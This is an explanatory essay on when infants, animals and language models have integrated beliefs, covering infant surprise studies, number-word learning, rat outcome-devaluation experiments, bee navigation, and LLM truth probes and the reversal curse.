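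The experimenter then taught the infants to connect the toy with a sound, a link they could not have discovered by looking. She moved the toy up and down for 12 seconds while a sound, such as a squeak, came from a hidden place in the middle of the stage. To test whether the infants had learned the connection, she put the toy next to a new one, first in silence and then with both toys moving while the sound played. An infant's learning score was the share of her looking that went to the original toy during the sound, minus its share during the silence. An infant who looked equally at both toys in silence but gave the original toy 70% of her looking during the squeak would score 0.2.

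Infants who had seen an impossible event learned the sound, whichever principle the toy had violated, while those who had seen a possible event showed no sign of having learned it. When the experimenters played a different sound at the test, 20 other infants who had seen impossible events did not look reliably more at the toy, which suggests that the earlier infants were not just staring at a toy that had behaved oddly. The impossible event also did not make infants learn better in general. Ten infants who saw a toy turn up behind the wrong screen and then heard the sound with a different toy did not learn to connect the sound with that second toy.

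In the last experiment, another 40 infants watched an event and then had a minute to play with the toy from it and a new toy. Half saw the event with the ramp and wall. The others saw a toy move along a surface and either stay on it or go past the edge and hang in mid-air. Infants who had seen a possible event explored both toys about equally, while those who had seen an impossible one preferred the toy from the event.

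This is the experiment Jenkin cites, in which infants tended to bang a toy that had gone through a wall and to drop one that had floated. Because dropping takes longer than banging, Stahl and Feigenson put the counts of the two on a common scale. They compared these infants with those who had seen the possible version of the same event. The pattern did not appear with the new toy. Each group had only ten infants, and the result for floating toys fell just short of statistical significance. *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2017) later extended the research to how children learn words.

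### Attention or explanation?

Directed attention is enough to explain why the infants learned the sounds. If the core system detects a conflict and draws an infant's attention to the toy, she will be more likely to learn whatever someone shows her about it. Similarly, a driver who hears a strange noise from the engine may notice a warning light she has ignored for weeks. Learning that the toy squeaks requires no information about solidity, and the squeak doesn't explain how the toy got past the wall.

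The banging and dropping are harder to explain by extra attention, because attention to a toy doesn't determine what infants do with it. Stahl and Feigenson think the infants were testing hypotheses about how the toy behaved. *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) points out that the infants may only have been trying to make the odd event happen again. Copying alone cannot explain why they acted differently from infants who saw possible events, since both groups watched much the same movements. It might explain the difference if infants are more inclined to copy surprising events.

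Perez and Feigenson therefore tested whether an explanation would satisfy infants. Eleven-month-olds saw a toy appear to go through a wall, and the experimenter then turned the wall round to show its face. Twenty-four infants saw a solid wall, while two other groups of 20 saw a wall with a hole large enough for the toy. The infants then had 30 seconds with the toy and a new one.

| What the infants saw | Extra time exploring the original toy |
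|---|---|
| Toy beyond a solid wall | 3.8 seconds |
| Toy beyond a wall with a hole (first group) | –1.6 seconds |
| Toy beyond a wall with a hole (second group) | –0.1 seconds |
| Toy stopped by a solid wall | 0.1 seconds |

If the impossible event had merely excited the infants, seeing a hole afterwards should have made little difference. Two findings make it less likely that the hole simply distracted them from the toy. They looked at the wall for about as long whether or not it had a hole, and those who looked longest at the hole were the least interested in the original toy, whereas looking longer at the solid wall had no such effect. However, the samples were small and the difference was only marginally significant in the second group. Perez and Feigenson also cite a 2016 study in which 12-month-olds could use information that came before a surprising event, but not the same information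 when it came afterwards.

The study provides some evidence that infants can combine a core expectation with something they learn later. An infant who loses interest in the toy after seeing the hole seems to have connected the hole with an unseen movement. But a system for tracking solid objects should itself take openings into account. The information about the hole may therefore have entered that system and resolved the conflict there without making any of the system's representations available for reasoning. A stronger test would use an explanation from outside the object system, such as the discovery that a puppet had been moving toys behind the screen.

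### Learning what "seven" means

Directed attention could help a child learn about almost anything, but Carey argues that core representations also supply some of the content of later beliefs. Her most detailed example is counting. None of the systems children start with can represent exactly seven things. Object files can represent only three or four things at once, while the approximate number system cannot distinguish ten things from eleven or represent exactly one. A child therefore cannot learn what "seven" means just by matching the word to a concept she already has.

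Carey thinks the child learns it by "Quinian bootstrapping", named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A person first learns a set of symbols that have little meaning apart from their relations to one another, and then uses other representations to give them more meaning. For counting, the process has five steps.

1. Soon after her second birthday, the child learns to recite the number words in order and to go through the motions of counting. At this stage, "one, two, three, four" means no more to her than "a, b, c, d".
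2. She learns the meaning of "one". She stores a model of a set with a single member in long-term memory, and applies the word to any set that she can match with it one to one. She takes the other number words to mean something like "some".
3. Some seven to nine months later, she learns "two" in the same way, using a model with two members. "Three" and then "four" follow.
4. She notices that the words she has learned for these small sets are also the first four words in her memorised list.
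5. She sees that going one word further along the list corresponds to adding one thing to the set, and concludes that this is true of the rest of the list. "Seven" must then mean one more than "six".

After children learn to count aloud, they take another year and a half to two years to work out how counting represents number. A child who understands only "one" and "two" can't give someone five toys, even if she can recite the numbers to ten. She also can't estimate which sets have five things in them, or say what number she would get by adding one toy to a set of five. Children who succeed at one of these tasks succeed at the others, which suggests that they have acquired a new understanding of number rather than a trick for one task.

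### Does the last step assume what it explains?

The induction in step 5 seems to require the concept it is supposed to produce. To conclude that each word stands for one more than the word before it, the child must apparently be able to think of one number as one more than another, which is already a large part of understanding whole numbers. In 2006, the psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues added that what the child knows about the first few words fits many patterns. For instance, the numbers might go round in a circle, like the hours on a clock. A child who picks the right pattern may already have known which one to look for.

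Rips and Susan Hespos also argued that if a child can get from her old concepts to the new ones, the new concepts must be translatable into the old, and so she would not have acquired a new way of representing anything. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey replies that translating is different from constructing. Someone who translates "je suis heureux" as "I am happy" expresses the same thought in a language she already has. The child cannot do this with "seven" because nothing in her earlier systems means exactly seven, so she has to build a system in which the word can have that meaning.

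Carey also doubts that a three-year-old who has just completed step 5 has any mental symbol for the relation "one more than". Like the number two in the cracker experiment, the relation is only implicit in how infants keep track of small sets, and after step 5 it is implicit in how the child counts. On this account, the child has learned a skill but may not be able to think about the relation itself until much later. The child can also check her guess against what she hears people say about numbers.

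This is a good answer to the objection that the child needs a concept of whole number from the start. It is less good at explaining why she chooses the right pattern, because hearing people count to 20 would not show her that the numbers don't start again at 1,000. Perhaps children never consider that possibility, but then their choice is partly explained by a bias towards the right pattern.

Carey's account of bootstrapping also requires the child to have some access to the outputs of her core systems, though not to their principles. The child can see two dolls become three and compare the sets without knowing how her object system opens files. But she must be able to store a representation of each set, compare it with others and connect it with a word. If core outputs were as isolated as Butterfill thinks, step 2 would be impossible unless she first formed some other representation of the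 same sets.

### Left of the blue wall

Spelke has proposed that language lets people combine the outputs of core systems that would otherwise remain separate. Grammatical rules apply to words on any subject, so a speaker can join a word for a direction to a word for a colour. Someone who understands the phrase "left of the blue wall" can think about a place that she could not pick out from the room's shape alone.

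The reorientation experiments seemed to show this happening. Hermer and Spelke used a rectangular room. If a toy is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner looks the same to a person who has lost her bearings. A single blue wall distinguishes the two. Toddlers ignored it, but adults usually went to the correct corner. Children began to succeed in the small room at around five or six, and those who could use "left" and "right" to describe where things were tended to do better.

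In 1999, Linda Hermer-Vazquez (formerly Hermer), Spelke and Alla Katsnelson tested whether adults needed language to do this. Adults repeated recorded speech aloud as they heard it, a task known as verbal shadowing. While doing so, they lost their bearings and searched for a hidden object. Like the toddlers, they searched both corners that fitted the room's shape. Other adults, who clapped along to a rhythm instead, still used the coloured wall, so the first group's difficulty did not seem to come from doing two things at once.

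However, the original room was only about four feet by six. Amy Learmonth, Nora Newcombe and colleagues found that toddlers could use landmarks to choose the correct corner in a room with sides twice as long. When the researchers compared the two sizes directly in 2002, young children combined the landmark with the room's shape in the large room but not in the small one. These children were too young to describe a place as left of a blue wall. Some fish can also combine a coloured wall with the shape of their tank.

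Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe re-examined verbal shadowing in 2008 and found that it did not stop adults from using the coloured wall in a larger room, or in a small room if they had explicit instructions about the task. A spatial secondary task interfered at least as much as shadowing did.

These findings show that people do not need language to combine a landmark with the shape of a room. Toddlers may rely more on a wall that is farther away because its direction changes less as they move about. The findings also weaken the case that reorientation is encapsulated. Language might still make the combination easier to form or remember, which would be what Carey calls a weak effect of language on thought.

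In a related proposal about number, Spelke suggests that children combine the systems for individual objects and approximate number directly, rather than as part of learning to count. This could give them some understanding of exact numbers before they master the number words. Carey finds it hard to see why, if this were possible, people without a count list or tally system would not do it too. Her examples are the Pirahã and Mundurukú of the Amazon, and deaf people who have invented their own gestures. The Pirahã and Mundurukú have languages with grammar, so if Carey is right about them, grammar alone isn't enough for concepts of exact large numbers. People may also need a particular set of symbols.

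### Finding the principles again

Carey and Spelke both think that some of what core systems represent becomes part of what children later believe. Butterfill argues in *On the Developmental Origins of Knowledge of Physical Objects* that this is an unstated assumption of many theories. He rejects it in favour of a view he calls rediscovery. On this view, a child has to find out from scratch about principles that her core systems have followed since infancy.

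Butterfill compares the mind to an organisation with a security department that knows a great deal about burglars and a research department that knows nothing about them. The researchers never see the security department's files, so they have to study burglary for themselves, but they work in a safe building and notice when the alarm goes off.

Newborn babies have a crude mechanism that detects faces and turns their eyes towards them. A second mechanism develops later and learns to follow faces more accurately. The first helps the second by ensuring that babies spend time looking at faces, but gives it no information about which things are faces. Grammar is a more extreme case. A student who learns the rules of English in a linguistics class has been following them for years, but she has to work them out from the sentences that she and other people produce.

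Core systems could also affect learning through feelings. Butterfill (2015), in *Only Phenomenal Expectations Connect Core Knowledge of Objects to Thought*, proposes that "phenomenal expectations" link the two. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, you can't see it, but your experience still isn't neutral about where it is going. Butterfill treats this expectation as roughly a sensation, which has a typical cause but does not represent that cause.

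In *Is There a Role for Metacognitive Feelings in Cognitive Development?*, Butterfill (2023) develops the idea using metacognitive feelings, which arise when one mental process monitors another. For example, the feeling that a face is familiar comes partly from how easily you process its features. You can have this feeling about a stranger, and it may persist even when you know you have never met them. People cannot tell from the feeling alone what it usually indicates, but they learn this over time.

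Butterfill suggests that surprise works in a similar way. When a toy appears on the wrong side of a wall, the infant's core system cannot find a possible path for it. This disrupts her mental processing and makes her feel surprised, so she keeps looking. But the feeling contains no information about where the toy is, which would explain why toddlers who look longer at such events still search in the wrong place.

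Separating the two kinds of process could be useful. Children can learn things that conflict with their core principles, such as how magnets work, and their mistaken theories do not interfere with the systems they use to get around. But the separation also means that they have to learn some things twice.

The feeling of surprise explains why Stahl and Feigenson's infants learned the sounds, but it explains less well why they banged or dropped the toys, because the same feeling could follow either kind of event. Butterfill could reply that the infants also saw what the toy did. An infant who feels surprised and remembers seeing the toy in mid-air might drop it to see what happens. Similarly, infants who lost interest after seeing the hole may already have learned from experience that things can go through openings.

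This reply is plausible, but it implies that infants rediscover something about walls and openings before their first birthday. That makes it harder to use isolation to explain why, more than a year later, they cannot find a ball by looking for a wall. Butterfill would have to say that the infants' early knowledge is very limited, or accept that poor attention and weak prediction explain much of the later failure.

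His account also predicts that slightly complicating a scene might increase the difference in how long infants look at possible and impossible events. This unusual prediction assumes that infants resemble adults, who seem to feel more surprised by an event when they have more to think about, although psychologists disagree about how to interpret this. If infants were reasoning from principles they knew, the complication would be more likely to get in their way.

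### What should children learn first, and how fast?

If children could use core outputs as premises without further learning, they should acquire the corresponding beliefs soon after they can think and talk about the subject. Number words do not fit this pattern, but causal expressions seem to, since children use them correctly almost from the start.

Carey's account predicts slow learning when a new concept goes beyond what any core system can represent. It also predicts that children should first learn "one", "two", "three" and "four" separately, and then grasp how the rest of the list works without having to learn "five", "six" and "seven" in the same way. Researchers have largely found this pattern, though children may grasp the rest of the list less suddenly than Carey first thought. She accepts newer evidence that some children know that later number words stand for larger sets before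 they know that each word adds exactly one. Her account also predicts another long delay when children meet fractions, because the counting list has no numbers between one and two. According to Carey, about half of the American students who take the SAT, a college entrance exam, do not understand fractions and decimals.

If Spelke is right about language, children should begin to combine information from two systems when they learn to use the relevant words together. The order in which they combine different systems would then depend on their vocabulary and could vary between languages. Toddlers' success in the larger room is evidence against this prediction for landmarks, but language could still play a larger role in other domains.

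On Butterfill's view, learning could be slow even when a core system already follows the right principle. The order in which children learn should depend on which events surprise them, what they can try for themselves and what other people show them. He would expect the long gap between infants' looking and toddlers' searching, but toddlers' difficulty in attending to the wall would also lead to a gap.

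Researchers could compare the accounts by teaching two-year-olds one of two rules about a new toy. Half the children would always see a red wall stop a ball, and the other half would always see the ball appear to pass through that wall and stop at a second one. The experimenters would keep both walls in view, draw attention to them equally often and record how many demonstrations each child needed before searching correctly. If core representations supply the content of new beliefs, children should learn the first rule more easily because it agrees with what their object system already represents. If those representations contribute only surprise, this agreement should give no advantage, and children might even learn the second rule faster.

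## How to test animals for belief

When an infant fails to use a representation, it is hard to tell whether the representation is isolated or the infant is too young to plan, remember or pay attention. Adult animals are a better test in this respect, and experimenters can control both what they learn and what they want. Experimenters can therefore test for integration by giving an animal a piece of information, changing one of its desires, and checking whether its behaviour changes before it has had a chance to learn the new behaviour directly.

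### The lever and the spoiled food

Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

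In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats averse to the food that the lever delivered pressed the lever less than rats averse to the free food.

Food must be withheld during the test, because if pressing had still produced it, the rats could have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty. The control group is also needed, because an aversion alone might make rats less active, and those rats had acquired one too. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, but in the second they alternated within every session, so a general dislike of the place where the rats had received the food they had come to dislike should have affected both groups. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the control group's aversion was about as strong as the other group's.

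An older theory of learning cannot easily explain the result. On that theory, food strengthens the rat's tendency to press the lever when it is present, and the rat need not represent the food. Making the food unpleasant somewhere else would then leave the tendency as strong as before. The rats must have stored information about which food the lever produced when the food was still good. This information must then have combined with an aversion they acquired later, in what looks like a very simple piece of practical reasoning.

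A rat may stop pressing a lever after its food has been spoiled even if it has no idea that pressing produces the food. The sight of the lever may remind the rat of the food and put it off. Experiments with two actions make this explanation less likely, since rats give up only the action whose food has been spoiled. But if each action has its own lever, each lever could still remind the rat of its own food. To show that a rat represents the effect of its action, an experimenter also has to change that effect.

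### When the rat goes on pressing

After long training, rats often press a lever just as much as before for food they would now refuse. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains the usual interpretation that the situation has come to trigger the response without the rat thinking of the food. Psychologists call such a response a habit, as opposed to a goal-directed action. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports the same pattern in mice, which pressed less for a devalued reward after short training but not after extended training.

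Repetition is only part of the explanation. Dickinson argued in 1985 that what matters is whether the animal still experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A well-trained rat presses the lever steadily and gets food steadily, so it rarely finds out what happens when it stops.

Bouton's laboratory found that rats formed a habit after about 360 rewarded presses when they could press a lever throughout a long session. Other rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, and their pressing was still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. These rats received no food during about half of the tones. When rats received food during every tone, they did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

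A rat that presses a lever out of habit still seems to have the information about what the lever produces. In one experiment, rats that had stopped responding to devaluation began to respond to it again after an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test. In other experiments, pressing was a habit in the box where the rats had practised it most but goal-directed in a box where they had never pressed before. Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses the earlier knowledge in a particular setting rather than erasing it. Like Elga and Rayo's Jack, a rat that fails the test may have the relevant belief without using it.

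An animal that keeps working for a food after eating its fill may also still want the food. Some researchers found that many people kept pressing a key for food after eating their fill of it, and concluded that habits can form in a single day, but those people may still have wanted the food. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by contrast, reports five failed attempts to create habits in people through extra practice. In one experiment, people cut their responses by 74% when the outcome had lost its value and by 2% when it had not, and extra training made no reliable difference.

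Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food or planned to eat it later. They trained 107 students for one day or three, using money instead of food, and then changed one of the outcomes so that it meant a loss. Extra training again had no effect, and most students stopped working for that outcome. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who carried on, and the researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies.

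Unchanged lever pressing after a reward is devalued has at least three possible explanations: the animal may lack the information, may have it but act from habit, or may still want the reward. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) reported that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after two, eight or 31, and it is hard to believe that two sessions were enough to form an ingrained habit. When the controls are good, reduced pressing is much easier to interpret than unchanged pressing.

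### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used experiments like these to say when an animal's action is intentional, meaning that the animal acts because it wants an outcome and believes the action will bring it about. If the desire explains the action, the action should change when the outcome loses its value. If the belief explains the action, the action should change when it no longer produces the outcome.

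Lever-pressing rats do well on both. They press less when food becomes just as likely without pressing. Like people, they also mistakenly keep acting as if their actions were effective when a signal, such as a sound, accompanies the rewards they did not earn.

Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the second test. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks could reach a bowl of food only by walking away from it, because the bowl retreated when they approached and followed them when they moved away. They kept chasing it and got food only about 30% of the time. Someone watching a chick run towards a bowl would naturally say the chick believed that running would get it there.

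The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about what an animal believes, because researchers can always change some other assumption about the animal instead. The chicks, for instance, might have kept their belief because approaching the bowl worked often enough. Allen and Bekoff also thought the criteria neglected how animals live and what they evolved to do.

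Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accept the first point and give an example that counts against their own position. A change from hunger to thirst affects what rats will work for only if they have previously consumed the rewards while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might expect a thirsty rat to work harder for sugar water than a hungry one and, when it didn't, wrongly conclude that its pressing was not intentional.

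But Heyes and Dickinson think we can be too cautious about negative results. People readily find purposes in sunflowers that turn to the light, and an account of belief that no result could count against would tell us little about animals. They also reply to the suggestion about occasional success with records from a pigeon that lost its food whenever it pecked at a light. When the pigeon eventually stopped pecking, food began to follow the light again, and this made it start pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The pecking returned because the pigeon had got food by not pecking, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it believed that pecking brings food.

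This is a good reply about pecking, though it leaves open whether the pigeon has beliefs that guide other things it does. It also doesn't address a different objection, which is that the criteria cover only beliefs about what one's own actions cause, and many beliefs aren't about that. For example, a woman who wants a beer and remembers that there is one in the fridge walks to the kitchen, but she need not think of her walking as a cause of anything.

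### What the results do to Evans's verdict

Evans denied that his rat believed the food was poisonous, because all the rat did was avoid the food that had made it ill. The rats in the devaluation experiments had a similar dislike, but it also made them press a lever less, even though the lever had never made them ill.

Yet his conclusion about poison still holds. We can explain the rats' behaviour by supposing only that they no longer want the food, much as someone who was once sick after eating oysters may be put off them without thinking that they are poisonous. In later experiments, rats that had been made ill after eating a food kept working for it until they tried it again and found that they disliked it. If they had believed the food was poisonous, they could have worked out straight away that there was no point in earning more.

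The information that pressing the lever brings that food is a better candidate for a belief, because it did combine with a change in what the rat wanted. Evans would still ask how many projects this information can serve, since devaluation removes one aim, eating the food, without supplying another. Suppose the unwanted pellets fell onto a pan, and the rat had learned separately that a heavy pan opens a gate to its pups. If the rat started pressing again for food it would not eat, it would be using the same information for an aim unrelated to appetite. It would then be much closer to the resourceful rat Wright imagined.

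Animals that store food show some variety in how they use information. In Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*, the philosopher Albert Newen suggests that an animal has a belief only if it can combine the same piece of information with different motives. For example, the information that food is available could lead the animal to eat the food or to hide it, depending on its motive. He also requires the information to have parts that the animal can use separately, such as what food there is, and where and when it is available.

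Some experiments test whether animals can combine two pieces of information, rather than just one piece with a desire. Western scrub jays hide different kinds of food. When they learn separately that one kind spoils sooner than another, they first visit the places where they hid that kind. In another experiment, rats found food in both a small dark room and a large white room in a maze. The next day, outside the maze, they got food in a different large white room and a shock in a different small dark one. Back in the maze, they went straight to the white room. Neither the jays nor the rats had previously gained anything by making these choices, so habit is not a good explanation.

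### Do bees have beliefs?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that animals much simpler than rats have beliefs. In his view, an animal has a mind if its perceptions produce beliefs, and these interact with separate desires to determine what it does, in ways that depend on what the beliefs and desires represent. He thinks these states must really exist inside the animal, and it isn't enough that we can predict its behaviour by talking as if they did.

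Many insects do not meet this standard. A digger wasp builds a tower over its burrow and then adds a bell-shaped top, which keeps parasites out. The wasp makes the tower taller if it sinks into the sand during building, but once the wasp has started the bell, it ignores the same problem and the bell ends up useless on the ground. A fixed series of steps, each with its own rule for when to stop, explains this better than a belief about what the tower is for.

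Carruthers thinks honey bees are different. They keep track of their position by combining the directions and distances they have flown (dead reckoning), and they learn where the sun will be at each time of day. A bee that has found food may dance on a vertical surface inside the hive. The angle of the dance from vertical gives the angle of the food from the sun, and the number of waggles gives the distance. Carruthers argues that bees can use the same information for different goals. A bee that represents nectar as 200 metres north of the hive will fly that distance north from the hive when it wants nectar, and the same distance south from the nectar when it wants to go home.

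The alternative is that bees have a separate mechanism for each activity, such as flying out, flying home, dancing and following a dance. Carruthers finds this wildly implausible, because each mechanism would have to repeat the same calculations of distance and direction. But mechanisms could share the result of a calculation without the bee having any beliefs. A weather app and a taxi app can both use a phone's location, though each can use it only for its own task. The trip home is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a bee can return by dead reckoning however it found the flowers.

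Bees' decisions are more promising evidence of belief. Bees are less likely to dance for a weak or distant source of nectar, and bees that follow a dance may ignore even a rich source if it is too far away, so they must combine distance and quality. Carruthers's most striking example is a report by James and Carol Gould that bees would not follow dances for a rich source of food on a boat in the middle of a lake, but became more willing as the boat neared the far shore. This suggested that bees check a dance against what they know about the area. However, in 2008 Margaret Wray and colleagues tested the idea again and found that bees did not reject dances for a place on a lake.

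Researchers also disagree about whether bees have a mental map. In 1986, James Gould reported that bees carried to a new place in a dark box flew directly to a familiar food source if they could see a prominent landmark, but others could not replicate this. Later, Randolf Menzel and colleagues found that bees released at random places could get home quickly. The bees might have used a map, or they might have learned which way to fly home from each of several landmarks.

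James Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 2014. They used an anaesthetic to disrupt the bees' internal clocks, so that any direction they took from the sun would be wrong. The bees set off in the wrong direction, but when they discovered the mistake they flew home as quickly and accurately as other bees. Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that this was not convincing evidence for a map, because bees might find their way by comparing the view around them with views they remember.

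A 2023 experiment by Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and colleagues bears more directly on belief. They caught bees that had just followed a dance and were leaving the hive, released them somewhere else and tracked them by radar. If a dance conveyed only flying instructions, the bees should have searched wherever those instructions led from the release point. They first flew in the direction the dance indicated, but their searches were biased towards the food's real location. So bees seem to learn from the dance where something is as well as what to do, though this still concerns only one goal, finding food.

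Heyes and Dickinson would not count a map alone as evidence of belief. Evolution can make behaviour look rational in the conditions an animal normally faces, so they ask whether the map guides sensible behaviour when those conditions change. Moving a bee after it has followed a dance is such a change, but a small one compared with what experimenters have done to rats.

Calvo Garzón objects in *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems* that if bees have minds by Carruthers's standard, so do plants. But it isn't clear that plants meet the standard. A shoot that grows towards light does not obviously have one state that represents where the light is and another that represents a goal, let alone use the first with several goals. A bigger difficulty for Carruthers is that we don't know how far bees use the same representation with several goals.

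### Thoughts about what is not there

José Luis Bermúdez sets a higher standard. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), he denies that animals without language can reason about their own thoughts, but he allows that some of them make real decisions. He thinks an animal must represent what its actions will bring about to make such a decision. Rats that press a lever for a particular food are good candidates. Bees may not be, because a bee that wants nectar and represents it as lying to the north could fly north without representing that doing so will get it the nectar.

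Carruthers replies that this standard is arbitrary, since a route through space is as much a means to an end as a lever is. He seems right that the woman who fetches a beer is acting on a belief. Bermúdez's condition is still useful in practice, because an experimenter can break the connection between an action and its result while leaving everything else the same, which is harder to do with a place.

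Elisabeth Camp is more concerned with when an animal can have a thought. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), she argues that conceptual thought requires being able to recombine representations and to entertain many of the resulting thoughts without directly perceiving what they are about. She does not think this takes language. A plausible example would be an ape that strips a twig before setting off for a termite mound it cannot see.

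Outcome devaluation goes some way towards showing that an animal can bring information to mind because it has a problem to solve. The rat responds to the value of food that isn't there, but the lever in front of it may prompt the thought. A bee in a dark hive represents flowers that may be far away, but a dance or the flight it has just made prompts it to do so. Neither case shows that the animal can bring the information to mind without such a prompt. An experiment could test this by requiring a rat to collect an object in one room that it will need to work a lever in another.

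Bees may also be unable to recombine their representations freely. They represent where nectar is in relation to the hive, but may never represent where it is in relation to pollen, though Evans's generality constraint seems to require that they be able to. Carruthers answers that they may have this ability but no interest in using it, just as people seldom have reason to think that mountains are harder to eat than rocks. In *Invertebrate Minds*, he argues that human thought satisfies the constraint only because people can suppose things they don't believe, as a child does when pretending that a banana is a telephone. If so, the constraint describes a human ability that thinking doesn't require.

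This defence is weak if nothing a bee does could show that it has the ability but is not using it, because the claim that it has the ability then explains nothing. Hurley (2003), in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons*, avoids this problem by dropping the requirement of general recombination. She argues that an animal can have reasons for acting within a limited context, such as its social life, provided that its reasons there form a connected whole and it can make mistakes. Such an animal would have what she calls "islands of practical rationality". A core system whose outputs served several aims within one domain might also count as an island, but Stich and Butterfill would not call its states beliefs.

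### What each test measures

The tests measure different things, which is one reason why the same animal can seem to pass one and fail another.

| Test | Premises it combines | Goals it serves | Revision by evidence | Resolution of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | None beyond what the action produces | One, which the animal has or loses | Not tested | Partly, if a habit gives way |
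| Changing what an action produces | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | Partly, if an old response persists |
| Scrub jays' food stores and the rats' two rooms | Two facts learned separately | Getting food, and for the rats avoiding a shock | Yes | Not tested |
| Bees' dances | Distance with quality, and perhaps with other locations | Mostly foraging | To some extent | The lake experiments, with conflicting results |

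Experimenters have tested revision more thoroughly than the other three, although it is the least useful for distinguishing beliefs from core outputs. They have rarely tested whether an animal can use one piece of information for several unrelated purposes, which is what Evans cared about most.

There is very little evidence about conflict, but the habit experiments show one way to get more. A rat that presses a lever for pellets it wouldn't eat from a dish is acting against its current preference, and moving it to a new box or giving it an unexpected meal is enough to stop the pressing. Hershberger's chicks kept running at the food bowl, even though it followed them every time they backed away.

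## Whether AI language models have integrated beliefs

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in a text. Unlike babies and rats, the models behind chatbots can answer questions on almost any subject, but a correct answer is weak evidence of belief. A model that gives 350°F as the right temperature for baking a cake may only have learned which number tends to follow certain words. It might then get the temperature wrong when someone words the question differently, or ignore it when writing a program to control an oven. Its information would be much like a two-year-old's expectation about a shelf, which affects where she looks but seldom where she searches.

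Researchers can test language models in ways they can't test children or animals. They can invent a fact, train a model on it and ask thousands of questions, putting each one to an identical copy that has no memory of the other questions. They can also record everything that goes on inside the model, although the recordings are often hard to interpret.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

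As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a separate, simpler program meant to detect from these numbers alone whether the model represents the sentence as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. A representation can meet each standard more or less fully.

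The first is accuracy. The representation should mostly be right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer, because one reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain its successes. The second is coherence. The representation should assign the same truth value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation. The third is uniformity, which requires the same kind of representation to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. The fourth is use, which means that the representation must help determine what the model writes.

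Accuracy and coherence are not enough by themselves. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built accurate probes using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences in earlier work, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably learned to detect a feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. A probe that looks for coherence can similarly detect what most Westerners believe instead of what is true, since the two may be about equally consistent. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models seem to represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

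Of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, only coherence and use have much in common with inferential integration. Coherence overlaps with Butterfill's requirement that beliefs come into approximately rational relations, and use overlaps with his requirement that they guide action. Neither he nor Stich requires accuracy, since people can have many false beliefs, and neither requires the mind to store all beliefs in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity for the practical reason that researchers need a representation they can find and read in new domains.

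A model could also do fairly well on all four standards without having beliefs in Stich's sense. It might represent "Paris is in France" as true and use this in true-or-false quizzes, but never to work out whether a traveller from Lyon to Paris needs a passport. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that there are no comprehensive tests of whether a model uses a representation across different tasks. Experiments that teach a model something new and then look for its effects elsewhere come closer.

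### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a surprisingly simple failure of this kind. The researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on facts about imaginary celebrities, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They worded each fact 30 ways but always kept the name and description in the same order. When the description had come first in training, the largest version of the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first, seeing the description made the correct name no more likely than a random one.

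The pattern also appeared with real facts, but it was weaker. OpenAI's later model GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

This failure doesn't show that the model lacked a belief. Elga and Rayo's Jack has the same trouble with his neighbour in 23-H, and human belief may often be fragmented in this way. But once Jack hears her name, he can use the information for many purposes. The more important question is whether a model can do the same when a question prompts it to recall a fact.

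The reversal curse persists in recent models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found accuracy near zero when they trained a small Google model, Gemma-3 4B, in the ordinary way. Changes to training help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions and got far better results on reversal tasks. Coda-Forno and colleagues instead hid some of the words and had the model fill them in. This raised Gemma's accuracy on imaginary celebrities to 45%, while an older kind of model that reads in both directions reached 86.4%.

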